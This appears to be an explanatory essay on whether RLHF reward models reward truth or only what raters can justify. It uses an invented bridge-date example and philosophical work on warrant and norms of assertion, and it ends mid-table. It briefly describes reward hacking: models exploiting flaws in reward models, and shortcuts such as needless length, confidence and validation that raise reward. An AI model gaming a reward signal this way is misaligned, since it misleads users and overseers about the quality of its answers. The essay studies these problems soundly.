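# Do reward models and approval training track truth, or what raters can justify?

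## How approval becomes a training signal, and how truth differs from warrant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful explanation, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant method of fine-tuning language models on human preferences. RLHF is a form of approval training, meaning any training that rewards answers because people, or a model standing in for people, prefer or accept them.

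Raters are the people who judge the answers. A rater has the answer and whatever else the task supplies, perhaps a search engine and ten minutes, and can reward only what those resources support, which may not be what is true. The resulting signal might therefore measure truth, what the raters had good reason to believe, or merely what they liked. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how a rater's choice shapes a model.

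### From raw text to a trained model

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses no raters. Developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until it predicts the next word well in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. A model that predicts people's writing well will also repeat the false things they often write, as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Truthful AI*. Their example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *Truthful AI* treats this as success at the training objective, so better prediction alone would not fix it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly concludes that training on text alone does not make truth the standard of correctness for a model's internal states.

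A pretrained model is also awkward to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then keeps going with text about the governor of Florida, an unrelated executive order and the calendar for 2009. It has the knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. Developers therefore train it on a set of good answers, still by next-word prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. The step used about 13,000 prompts, and raters wrote the example answers.

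Raters then compare answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records only which answer the rater put higher. In other projects, raters see two answers and mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one, though developers often reduce the scale to "better" or "worse" before training. Because the judgement is relative, the winning answer need not be correct, and Lambert stresses that it may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers. The judgement also depends heavily on what the developers ask for. OpenAI's team put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they evaluated the finished models.

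Raters are too slow to score all the new answers that the next stage needs scored, so developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It usually starts as a copy of the language model from the previous step, altered to output a score instead of a next word. For every pair in the raters' data, the fitting procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The usual formula converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. The fitted model can then score any answer, including ones unlike any that a rater has seen.

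*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, with an arbitrary zero point for each prompt and scores that are extrapolations away from the labelled data. A high score is a prediction that raters like those who made the comparisons would choose this answer over others. The fitting process does not check answers against the facts. Any information a reward model contains about bridges or blood pressure came from the text used in pretraining and later fine-tuning, or from the raters' choices.

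In the last stage, developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. They also lowered the score by a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point, because a model optimised too hard against an imperfect score begins to exploit its flaws. Optimisation strength is how far training moves a model from its starting behaviour to increase reward. This stage produces the trained model that users interact with. OpenAI's team acknowledged that training had fitted this model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

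Direct preference methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Product ratings, such as the thumbs up or down beneath a chatbot's answer, work the same way with users as the raters, although Lambert notes that some applications use such data only for evaluation. AI judges, which are language models that compare answers according to written instructions, can replace human raters. The judge's evidence and skill then limit the feedback, as a person's would have.

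### Truth, warrant and approval

Some answers make no claim that could be true or false. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, and no record can settle that as one could settle who was president. The distinction below between truth and warrant concerns answers, or parts of answers, that make a claim about the world.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on anyone's evidence for the claim. Evans and colleagues adopt a deliberately minimal notion of truth, on which the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers have proposed more demanding theories, some of which tie truth to evidence, but the minimal notion is enough to distinguish truth from warrant.

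Warrant consists of the grounds that justify a particular person in asserting or accepting a claim at a particular time. A historian with an archive may have warrant for a claim when a stranger with a phone has none, and the historian may lose it when new evidence turns up. Training depends on rater warrant, which is what a rater is justified in accepting given the evidence, time, tools and skill that the rating task allows. Rater warrant depends more on the task than on the rater's conduct. A rater who never opens the sources fails to gain all the warrant available, and a developer can make more available by supplying better sources or more time.

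The trained model may also have different evidence from the rater, since its pretraining may have included documents the rater never saw. Evans and colleagues faced this issue when designing a public standard for truthful AI. They aimed the standard at "negligent" falsehoods because people often don't know which statements are false. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have worked that out. So even though the standard's goal is truth, it still depends on the evidence available to the system.

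A rater approves an answer by preferring or accepting it. They may do so because the date checks out, the reply is kind or the list looks tidy, but an ordinary preference label does not record the reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models a single preference as a blend of factual accuracy, coherence, politeness, length and other qualities, with weights that change from one comparison to the next. Coyne observes that when a task asks only which output a rater prefers, the choice need not count as evidence about anything. Only approval is recorded in the training data, so truth and warrant affect training only to the extent that they influence approval.

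In an invented example, a user asks what year the stone bridge at Aldermoor opened. The correct year is 1874. Two answers are identical except that the first gives 1874 and the second gives 1847. The rater has five minutes and a respected regional encyclopedia, which lists 1847 because a typesetter once swapped two digits. The rater looks up the bridge, finds 1847 and chooses the second answer.

This rater did the job properly. The rater had no evidence of a misprint, and picking 1874 on a hunch would have been worse work. The label still rewards the false answer over the true one. Hiring more raters would not help if they all used the same encyclopedia, and their agreement would look like reliability.

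In the example, the 1874 answer is true but neither warranted nor approved. An answer can also have only warrant or only approval. Suppose a curt answer gives 1847, as the encyclopedia does, and the rater rejects it for a friendlier one. The curt answer is warranted but false. Or suppose the rater doesn't check the encyclopedia and picks an answer that gives 1862 in confident, polished prose. That answer is approved, but it is false and the encyclopedia doesn't support it.

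An answer can be true or false, and either warranted or unwarranted for the rater, which gives four cases. A rater who approves the answer rewards something different in each case. In the table, "warranted" means that the rating task gives the rater sufficient grounds to accept the answer.

| Answer | For the rater | In the bridge example | What approval rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Warranted | The encyclopedia has 1874 and the answer gives 1874 | A truth that the rater's evidence supports |
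| False | Warranted | The encyclopedia has 1847 by misprint and the answer gives 1847 | A falsehood that the rater's evidence supports |
| True | Unwarranted | The encyclopedia has 1847 by misprint and the answer gives 1874 | A truth, by luck: the rater went on a hunch or liked the style |
| False | Unwarranted | The encyclopedia has 1874 and the answer gives 1847 | A falsehood that the rater could have caught |

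When the encyclopedia is right, the true answer is also the warranted one, so a rater's choice doesn't show which of the two the rater followed. A rater who approves 1847 in that situation has fallen short of the available evidence. The misprint creates a divergence case, a question on which truth and rater warrant differ because the rater has good grounds for accepting a false answer or lacks them for accepting a true one. With the misprint, a conscientious rater wrongly approves 1847 and rejects 1874, and only a careless or lucky rater would approve 1874.

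The evidence about what a signal measures therefore comes from divergence cases, but these are hard to identify from within the rating task. The rater in the example cannot tell that the bridge question is one of them. Only someone who has seen the town's own records, or another source better than the one the task supplied, could recognize it. The labels look the same whether a set of comparisons contains a handful of such questions or a great many.

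### What the signal might be tracking

Here, a signal tracks something if changing that thing, and nothing else, would change which answers the process rewards. To test this in the bridge example, we would rerun the whole process, including the rating and fitting, with one detail changed.

The signal might track truth, in which case a different opening year would change the reward even if the encyclopedia's entry stayed the same. The raters could hardly cause that change, since they only have the entry. But the reward model was built from a language model whose pretraining data may have included the correct date, so it might score the true answer higher despite some of its labels. Whether reward models do this is an empirical question.

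Alternatively, the signal tracks rater warrant, and tracks truth only as far as warrant does. If the misprint were corrected, the reward would move to 1874, but if the bridge had opened in a different year and the entry stayed the same, the reward would not change. Such a signal can still be good, because most entries in a respected encyclopedia are right, so raters who follow it mostly reward true answers. Its distinguishing feature is that its errors occur where the raters' evidence is poor, and checking the same sources more carefully doesn't remove them.

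The signal may also track cues that fall short of even warrant. In that case, neither the date nor the entry makes much difference, and the longer or more confident answer gets the higher reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining why a reward model prefers one answer to another, counts correctness, reasoning and relevance as real improvements. It counts needless length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as shortcuts when they increase reward without a matching gain in substance.

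In an August 2024 comment reproduced by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people rather than the real objective of solving the problem. The remark is a useful warning, but "looks good" combines two of the possibilities above. A date may look good to one rater because it matches the encyclopedia they checked, and to another, who checked nothing, because the sentence sounds confident. Better reference works would improve only the first rater's labels.

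An approval signal can reflect both truth and warrant, in proportions that vary with the task. A rater can redo a short sum, so truth and warrant almost always agree there. For long technical arguments, Evans and colleagues warn that a rater may mark a false statement as true or uncertain just because it is complex and hard to evaluate. They add that it is often easier to judge whether a statement is witty or appealing than whether it is true. A single answer can contain both easy and hard claims. A rater might check the year the Aldermoor bridge opened, take on trust the paragraph explaining why its arches have stood so long, and then give the whole reply a single mark.

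## Choosing the standard: truth, present warrant or lasting warrant

In the invented Aldermoor case, a rater relied on a misprinted encyclopedia and rewarded 1847 as the year a bridge opened, when the true year was 1874. That label is an error if an auditor compares it with the truth, but sound work if the auditor compares it with the evidence the rater had. An auditor therefore has to choose a standard before counting errors. Philosophers have argued over much the same choice since the 1930s. Their main candidates are the truth of a claim, the warrant someone has for it now, and a warrant that would last through any further inquiry.

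### Dewey's warranted assertibility

The case for present warrant goes back to the American pragmatist John Dewey, who introduced the term "warranted assertibility". According to the entry *Warranted Assertibility*, he wanted to avoid the implications of the word "truth". By the entry's definition, an assertion is warranted when it is adequately justified in the circumstances in which the speaker makes it. That justification consists of the evidence behind the assertion and how reliably it guides people who act on it.

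Dewey, in *Logic* (1938), described inquiry as something living creatures do when a settled situation breaks down. A person meets a problem, searches, and arrives at a belief or assertion that settles it. No settlement is final, because each one creates the conditions for new problems. Dewey also thought that even careful people can be wrong, because they have to work with habits and concepts shaped by past conditions, which may not suit the future results they want. He therefore thought inquirers should treat their conclusions as provisional, which the earlier pragmatist Charles Peirce had called fallibilism.

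The Aldermoor rater fits this description well, because they properly used a good tool on the one entry where it failed. But a rater usually has only half of what Dewey meant by warrant. The rater sees the evidence but labels the answer before anyone has acted on it, so the label can't reflect how reliably the answer guides action. A programmer who runs a model's code before approving it comes closer to Dewey's notion than a contractor who only reads the code.

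Bertrand Russell objected to judging whether something happened by the consequences of believing it. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he imagined being asked whether he had drunk coffee with his breakfast. An ordinary person would try to remember. A disciple of Dewey, Russell joked, would have to believe each answer in turn and compare how the two beliefs worked out. The disciple would then need to know what the consequences had been, and any claim about them would have to be tested by its own consequences.

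Dewey had replied to an earlier version of this complaint in 1941, in "Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth". He said that he had been defining knowledge, and that the consequences he meant were those that resolve the problem under inquiry, not whatever pleases the believer. This is a fair answer to the joke, because if the problem is to find out what someone drank, memory and a dirty cup resolve it. But Russell's underlying point still holds. Nothing anyone later found in an encyclopedia could change when the bridge opened, so an inquirer can do everything Dewey asks and still give the wrong year.

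### Wright's negation argument

The misprint is one case in which truth and warrant differ. The British philosopher Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), gave a general argument that they must differ. McKinnon (2012) sets out this argument step by step in *Reasonable Assertions*. The argument begins from the minimal notion of truth, on which, for any claim P, "P" is true if and only if P.

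1. The same rule applies to the denial of a claim: "not-P" is true if and only if not-P.
2. Negating both sides of the original rule gives: not-P if and only if "P" is not true.
3. Together these give: "not-P" is true if and only if "P" is not true.

Replacing "true" with "warranted" gives the claim that "not-P" is warranted if and only if "P" is not warranted. The "only if" direction holds, since evidence that justifies denying a claim does not also justify the claim. The "if" direction fails whenever the evidence settles neither. If the encyclopedia has no entry for the Aldermoor bridge, the rater has no warrant for "the bridge opened in 1874", but that doesn't give the rater warrant for "the bridge did not open in 1874". Because the equivalence holds for "true" but not for "warranted", the two words differ in extension, meaning the set of claims to which each applies.

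These steps don't require every claim to be either true or false. Someone could still resist by denying that "not-P" is true whenever "P" is not. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer did this for mathematics. Jülich (2026) explains in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that Brouwer held that a mathematical claim has no truth value until someone proves or refutes it. For example, nobody has settled whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi. Whatever the merits of this view for pi, applying it to bridges would mean that the Aldermoor bridge had no opening year until somebody discovered it.

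Jülich draws a narrower lesson from Brouwer and doesn't change the logic of truth. He proposes that an AI system answering high-stakes public questions should assert or deny a claim only when it can show grounds that people can check and contest. When the grounds don't support exactly one side, the system should return "Undetermined". This status describes what the system is entitled to say, and the claim itself may still be true. A rater comparing two unqualified statements of a date often has no such option and has to pick one even when the encyclopedia doesn't give the date.

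The negation argument relies on cases where evidence is missing. In the misprint case, there is evidence, but it supports the wrong answer. Hilary Putnam described a historical case of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Three thousand years ago it was very likely rational to accept that the earth is flat, and it no longer is. But nobody should say that the claim used to be true, since that would mean the earth had changed its shape. Unlike truth, justification can be lost. When someone opens the Aldermoor town records, 1847 stops being a justified answer, but the bridge's actual age doesn't change.

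Despite this difference, Wright held that truth and warranted assertibility "coincide in normative force". He meant that both guide what people assert, and that any reason to think one applies to a claim is also a reason to think the other does. For example, a rater would consult the same encyclopedia whether told to pick the true answer or the answer the evidence supports.

Wright argued against deflationism, the view that the rule "'P' is true if and only if P" captures nearly everything about truth. He thought that only some further property of truth could explain how the norms of truth and warrant guide people identically and yet apply to different claims. McKinnon disagrees, using an example in which John guesses, with no evidence, that a friend has ten coins in a pocket. The friend has counted them and replies, "That's true, but you're not warranted in your assertion." The friend agrees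 with what John said without endorsing his saying it, so a reason to think the claim true need not be a reason to think that John had warrant for it. McKinnon explains this through warrant instead of truth. Having warrant means aiming properly at truth, and someone can do that and still be wrong.

An auditor doesn't have to decide who is right about deflationism, because McKinnon and Wright both accept that truth and warrant don't apply to exactly the same claims. But the coin example shows that an auditor who calls an answer "warranted" also needs to say for whom and when.

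### Warrant that lasts

Since present warrant can disappear, several philosophers have looked for a kind that lasts. Peirce had described truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end, and Dewey, in a footnote to *Logic*, called this the best definition he knew. Putnam proposed in 1981 that a true claim is one that would be rationally acceptable under ideal conditions for judging it. On this view, people three thousand years ago could be warranted in believing that the earth was flat without the belief being true, because they were not judging it under ideal conditions.

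Wright thought the negation argument also applied to Putnam's account. The equivalence holds for "warranted under ideal conditions" only if those conditions would settle every question one way or the other. Jülich draws on this criticism when he warns against assuming that evidence is complete. A fire, for example, might have destroyed every record of the Aldermoor opening. Putnam could broaden "ideal conditions" to include having stood on the bridge that morning, but the standard would then require evidence that no investigator can now obtain.

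Wright's alternative was superassertibility, a precise form of what an auditor might call lasting warrant. A claim is superassertible if people could reach some body of information that warrants it, and if that warrant would survive any closer scrutiny and any additional information. The encyclopedia warrants the claim that the bridge opened in 1847 only until someone checks the town records, so that claim is not superassertible. The claim that it opened in 1874 is superassertible if the records are sound and nothing else would overturn them.

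Whether lasting warrant amounts to truth depends on whether there are truths that no one could ever discover. Michael Dummett's "Truth" (1959) considers the claim that Jones was brave, where Jones has died without ever facing danger. A realist may say that Jones either had a brave character or did not, so the claim is true or false even if no one could find out which. Dummett doubted that people are entitled to assume this. They learn the word "brave" from situations in which they can tell whether it applies. He asked how they could understand what it would be for the claim to be true if no situation, past or future, would reveal its truth.

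Dummett's challenge is stronger for Jones's courage than for the opening of a bridge. Even if every trace of the opening disappeared, most people would still say that the bridge opened in some particular year. On that view, a claim that gives the right year is true but not superassertible, because no information anyone could reach would support it. Lasting warrant therefore matches truth only in areas where inquiry could in principle uncover every truth.

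The table shows how the standards classify some approvals in the Aldermoor case. In each row, the bridge opened in 1874.

| What the rater approves | Judged by truth | Judged by present warrant | Judged by lasting warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847, which the encyclopedia gives by misprint | Error | No error | Error, because the town records overturn it |
| 1874, on a hunch, against the same misprint | No error | Error | No error |
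| 1874, with no entry to consult and every record destroyed | No error | Error | Error, because no inquiry could support it |

The choice of standard also affects how later evidence bears on old labels. If the town records turn up two years after the rating, an auditor who uses truth or lasting warrant can conclude that the reward for 1847 was wrong when the rater gave it. An auditor who uses present warrant can't, because the records were not part of the rating task. Under that standard, the discovery changes what a rater may accept from now on, but the old label stands unless the discovery also shows that the rater overlooked something available at the time.

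### Whether the difference matters in practice

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that philosophers made too much of the distinction between truth and justification. Rorty (2010), in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, first published in 1995, argued that the distinction makes no difference to anyone's decisions about what to do. He reasoned that a person who doubts whether a belief is true can resolve the doubt only by looking for further reasons for and against it, and would check whether the belief is justified in the same way.

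Knowles (2026) explains that Rorty regarded attempts to reduce truth to justification as futile, and denied only that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry. In earlier work, Rorty had allowed a cautionary use of "true", in which saying that a belief is justified but perhaps not true reminds us that a better-informed audience might reject it.

Rorty's argument is convincing about the moment of rating. The Aldermoor rater could not have done better by trying harder to follow the truth, since the encyclopedia was the only source available. But other people make decisions about the same labels. Suppose that careful raters produce 10,000 labels from an encyclopedia that gets 2% of its dates wrong, and that the questions cover its entries evenly. About 200 of the labels will reward false answers without any rater being at fault. A developer deciding whether to pay for access to archives has to weigh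 those 200 against the cost. The developer might accept 200 wrong answers about bridges, but 200 wrong answers about drug doses would be alarming. To make this calculation, the developer has to treat a fully justified answer as possibly false.

Rorty could reply that the 2% figure is itself a justified belief, which somebody reached by comparing the encyclopedia with better sources. On this account, the developer is comparing weaker justification with stronger justification, not comparing beliefs directly with the truth. That seems correct as far as it goes. It also gives an auditor most of what they need, because it accepts that better justification can later overturn what the raters were justified in believing at the time. Rorty had a similar debate with the French philosopher Pascal Engel, who held that truth keeps a distinct role in intellectual and daily life. Olsson, in *Engel vs. Rorty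 on Truth*, judges that the debate ended in a standoff.

The Australian philosopher Huw Price answered Rorty by looking at disagreement in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), whose original version he recalls presenting at a 1999 workshop with Rorty at the Australian National University (Price 2026). Price distinguished three ways an assertion can be wrong. The speaker may not believe it (a failure of sincerity) or may believe it without adequate grounds (a failure of justification). The assertion may also be false, and Price argued that speakers treat this as a fault even when the assertion is sincere and well supported.

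To show what the norm of truth does, Price imagined speakers who lack it but have the norms of sincerity and justification. When one of them hears an opposing claim, he can object only if the other person doesn't believe it or has no grounds for it. Otherwise the two opinions can coexist, like two different orders in a restaurant. Real speakers take an opposing claim as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, which gives them a reason to argue and look for more evidence. The norm of truth therefore changes what people do, even though it gives no single speaker extra help in choosing what to say.

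Suppose one rater has the misprinted encyclopedia and approves 1847, while another has a railway guide and approves 1874. Both labels are correct by the standard of present warrant, so there is nothing to investigate. If the standard is truth, at least one label is wrong, so someone has a reason to check the town records and will find the misprint. A developer who merely takes a majority vote discards this evidence of an error. Rorty might say that a habit of seeking better justification whenever people disagree would work equally well. But a rater whose label is already justified needs some reason to keep looking, and Price can supply one, which is that two contradictory labels can't both be right.

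Price's reply is limited when applied to rating, because disagreement can expose an error only if somebody disagrees. Raters who rely on the same misprinted encyclopedia won't disagree about the facts it gets wrong.

### Where approval settles the matter

Everything so far concerns claims that can be wrong whatever people think of them. Many of the answers that raters judge are different, and Wright's pluralism about truth offers a way to treat them separately. He thought truth might consist in different things in different areas of discussion. A word works as "true" in an area if it obeys certain platitudes. According to McKinnon, the main ones are that asserting a claim presents it as true and that every claim has a significant negation. In some areas, probably including morality, Wright thought superassertibility could play this role. In others, truth would involve a fit with facts that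 don't depend on anyone's ability to discover them.

Taste is the clearest case for the modest treatment. It makes little sense to say a soup is delicious in a way no one could ever taste, so there is no hidden fact for raters to miss. Two people may even be able to disagree about the soup without either being at fault, though philosophers dispute whether such "faultless disagreement" exists. Buekens (2009), in *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste*, argues that it is impossible and traces the impression that it occurs to what speakers express when they talk about taste. Price also contests Wright's treatment of these cases, and he takes an expressivist view of truth in the areas where Wright thinks truth involves something more substantial. An expressivist explains a piece of language by what people do with it, not by a property it describes.

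An auditor can leave this dispute open. On any of these views, checking a rater's choice between the two goldfish poems for truth would be pointless, though it could be useful to know whether the raters' tastes resemble those of the poems' eventual readers.

House style is slightly different, because an editor's approval can make a usage correct. If a newspaper's editor chooses "per cent" over "percent", then "per cent" is correct for that paper. A contractor's label can still be wrong, because the contractor may misread the style guide or misjudge what the editor would prefer. So approval settles correctness only when it comes from the person whose decision sets the standard, and in most training data that person isn't the rater.

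One way to sort a question is to ask whether its right answer would change if the relevant people changed their minds. If the editor switches to "percent", the right spelling changes that day, though labels from the previous year remain right for that year. If every historian comes to believe that the Aldermoor bridge opened in 1847, it still opened in 1874. Drug doses are like the bridge's opening date, although they can look like house style because committees issue guidelines on them. A committee can change the dose it recommends, but not what the drug does to a patient's kidneys. An answer that reports the guideline correctly may therefore still be dangerous as advice.

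Some questions combine both sorts. Jülich discusses a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A committee can investigate the factual question of whether payments bought favourable lease terms. Whether the sum was large enough to count as serious depends on a threshold, $500,000 in Jülich's example, which some institution chose and has to defend. A rater who gives the whole answer one mark judges the evidence and the threshold together. An auditor should check them separately, comparing the payments with the best records available and the threshold with the rule then in force.

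### Choosing an audit standard

For factual questions, the strongest reason to choose truth is that mistakes caused by bad sources still count as errors. If a developer replaces the raters' encyclopedia with a worse one, labels that conscientiously follow it still count as correct under present warrant. An audit against truth would find more errors. Truth also gives the auditor one standard for raters who had different evidence, which makes their labels comparable.

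Truth is hard to obtain, so in practice an auditor uses gold labels, which are verdicts from a stronger process than the rater's, such as a historian checking the town records. The historian also has only warrant, and may be mistaken. An audit against truth therefore needs evidence that the raters lacked, a reason to think that evidence is more reliable than theirs, and a record of the questions on which even the stronger process gave no verdict. Omitting those questions without saying so would make the labels look better than they are.

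Present warrant is easier to measure and fairer to the rater. An auditor can give a second, careful rater the same question, sources and time limit, and see whether the label holds up. The auditor needs a record of the time and tools allowed, and a copy of the sources as they stood on the day of the rating, since a website may have corrected a misprint since then. The result shows whether raters did their work well, which a developer needs to know before retraining them, but it doesn't reveal errors in the sources.

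Lasting warrant is the closest to what investigators can accumulate. An auditor can report which inquiries a verdict has survived so far, although nobody can show that it will survive every future one. Those inquiries need to be independent. Five people who look up the same encyclopedia entry have tested the verdict once, while a newspaper from the week of the opening and a contractor's invoice would be two further tests. This standard also suits questions on which Wright's modest notion of truth is the only one available. Its drawback is that the audit never quite finishes, because someone has to return to old labels when new sources appear.

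For dates, doses and other matters of fact, it is sensible to define an error by truth, estimate truth with gold labels that have stood up to independent checks, and measure present warrant separately. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 rater-approved answers about bridges carefully rated again with the same encyclopedia, which turns out not to support 80 of them. The town records show that 50 answers are false, of which 30 are among the 80 unsupported answers and 20 are among the 920 supported ones. If the developer trained the raters to approve only what the encyclopedia supports, they would approve 20 false answers instead of 50, but they would also reject 50 true answers that they currently approve. The remaining 20 false answers come from errors in the encyclopedia. If a surveyor's notebook later shows that the town records were wrong about four of the bridges, the auditor should correct the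 count and keep the old one on file with its date and source.

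## Writing the question that raters answer

Raters answer one particular question, even if an auditor later judges their labels by a different standard. If the form asked only which answer they preferred, nobody can tell afterwards which raters had checked the source and which had liked the tone. The question's wording limits what the labels can contain, and developers have to choose it before they fit a reward model.

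### Four questions about one answer

Suppose the Aldermoor encyclopedia contains the misprint, and a model answers that the bridge opened in 1847. The developer could ask the rater any of four questions.

The question "Which do you prefer?" measures overall preference, so a rater who judges by a friendly opening follows the instruction as well as one who judges by the entry.

Asking raters "Is it true?" makes truth the target, though they can still answer only from the evidence they have. Most would look up the entry and say yes. But raters can also use anything else they know, so someone who grew up in Aldermoor and remembers the bridge's centenary in 1974 would say no.

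If the question is "Does the evidence shown support it?", raters can't use that knowledge. The rater from Aldermoor now has to answer yes for 1847, because the entry gives that year. The label records how well the claim fits the source, and a developer can check it by giving the same page to a second rater.

Raters who are asked "Would you stand behind it?" have to treat the answer as their own statement, so the stakes affect their judgment. A rater might stand behind a bridge's date based on one entry but want a second source for a drug dose. The question doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two careful raters may apply different thresholds.

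Small changes matter here. Coyne points to a considerable literature on surveys in which minute differences in wording substantially changed people's answers.

### Norms of assertion as rating rules

Philosophers have long debated when someone may flatly state that something is so, which is close to asking "Would you stand behind it?" They call the proposed rules norms of assertion, and a developer could turn any of them into an instruction for raters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys the main candidates.

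Timothy Williamson's rule is that one must assert only what one knows. It explains why listeners can challenge almost any claim with "How do you know?", even if the speaker never mentioned knowing. It also explains why "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true, and why many people object when someone says flatly, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose. The claim about the ticket is overwhelmingly probable, but many people would deny that the speaker knows it.

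Matthew Weiner considers this too strict, because people make acceptable predictions about things they don't yet know. His rule requires only that the claim be true. Jennifer Lackey's rule instead requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if it is false or the speaker doesn't believe it. For example, a teacher might understand the evidence for a theory and teach it as correct, although her religious faith keeps her from believing it.

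An auditor who knows that the bridge opened in 1874 would assign different grades under the three rules. In the table, each answer counts as a claim by the rater.

| Answer and its grounds | Knowledge (Williamson) | Truth (Weiner) | Reasonable belief (Lackey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847, from the misprinted entry | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1874, on a hunch, against the misprinted entry | Fail | Pass | Fail |
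| 1874, from an entry whose author wrote 1847 in error and whose typesetter then swapped the digits | Fail, on most accounts | Pass | Pass |

In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. The rater has good grounds but gets the year right only by luck, which most philosophers would not call knowledge.

Defenders of the knowledge rule say that someone who repeats an error from a respected encyclopedia breaks the rule but has an excuse. Critics object that this reply adds more senses in which an assertion can be proper. Whatever its merits in philosophy, a developer can use the distinction by marking the answer as wrong without marking down the rater.

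Raters can't apply the instructions as the table does, because they don't know the real year. Sincere raters who rely on the misprint will report that 1847 is true and that they know it, so all three instructions produce the same label. The labels differ when raters can see that their evidence isn't enough for knowledge. A rater who passes only what they would know should reject "this ticket will lose" and accept "this ticket will almost certainly lose", while a rater who passes whatever is reasonable to believe could accept both. The choice of instruction therefore affects how much training rewards answers that express uncertainty.

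### Whether people fault a justified falsehood

Raters bring their own sense of what a speaker may say, so it helps to know whether ordinary people fault someone who had good grounds for a claim but was wrong. John Turri tested this in an experiment published in 2013. Graham (2023) describes the experiment in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, while arguing for the opposing view that everyday norms require neither knowledge nor truth.

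Turri had participants read about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps an inventory that is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and she checks the inventory, which lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and the other half read that this was one of the rare times it was wrong. Turri asked everyone whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Over 80% of those who read that the inventory was wrong said she should not, compared with 3% of the others. Since Maria's evidence was the same in both versions, Turri concluded that people apply a rule requiring truth. He later argued that the rule requires knowledge.

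Markus Kneer (2018), Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel (2019), and Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann (2021) objected to the word "should". People may say that someone should do something because a rule demands it or because it would serve that person's aims. Maria presumably wants to tell her guest the truth, and claiming to own the watch would defeat that aim even if it broke no rule.

Marsili and Wiegmann tested it by rerunning the experiment almost word for word. Of 202 participants, 180 (89%) said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. The researchers split these 180 into two equal groups and asked for their reasons. In the first group, people could tick any of three reasons, or none, and 91% ticked that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation, and 2% that there would be bad consequences for the guest. In the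 second group, people had to choose between two reasons, and 64% said that Maria would fail in her intention without necessarily violating a rule, while 35% said that she would also violate one.

Graham concludes that Turri's question failed to measure the norm of assertion. That seems right for most participants, but 35% is a sizeable minority. Both of the second group's options also included the failed intention, so nobody could report only a broken rule. The follow-up shows only what people meant by "should", not what they think Maria is permitted to say. Reuter and Brössel, Kneer, and Marsili and Wiegmann therefore tested permission more directly, using false claims made on good grounds. Graham counts the results as evidence that people don't require assertions to be true.

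Researchers also dispute the details of the story. Reuter and Brössel removed the line stating that Maria knew her inventory was imperfect, and Turri replied to them in 2021. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes Marsili's proposal for accommodating both sets of intuitions. On his view, truth is the aim of assertion and its standard of success, but an assertion can be permissible without being true.

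The dispute matters for rating forms. Participants knew that the inventory was wrong, but Maria did not. Raters are in the same position as those participants if they have the town records and must say whether the model "should" have answered 1847. Some would mark the answer down because it is wrong, and others would pass it because the model had only the encyclopedia entry. A form can avoid this problem by asking two separate questions: "Is 1847 the right year?" and "Given only this entry, was it acceptable to answer 1847?"

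Some philosophers doubt that language models can assert anything. Raters can still use the norms of assertion to grade model outputs, because a reader may rely on a sentence whether or not its source has beliefs. Jülich notes that an output can function as a proxy assertion when a person or organisation authorises or adopts it. Norms based on truth or reasonable support transfer most easily, since a rater can apply them to the sentence and the evidence. The knowledge norm needs some adjustment, such as asking whether the rater would know the claim on the same grounds.

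### What raters are there to do

A clearly worded question can still leave raters unsure whose judgement they should give. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule the raters freely. In the evidence role, raters supply independent information about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, raters decide the matter because they represent the public, and the designers have agreed to be bound by their decisions to some degree.

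Each role affects how a developer runs the project. The table separates the two kinds of evidence because they require different methods.

| Role | Selecting raters | Checking their work | Pooling their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels, or with other raters | One verdict per item usually suffices |
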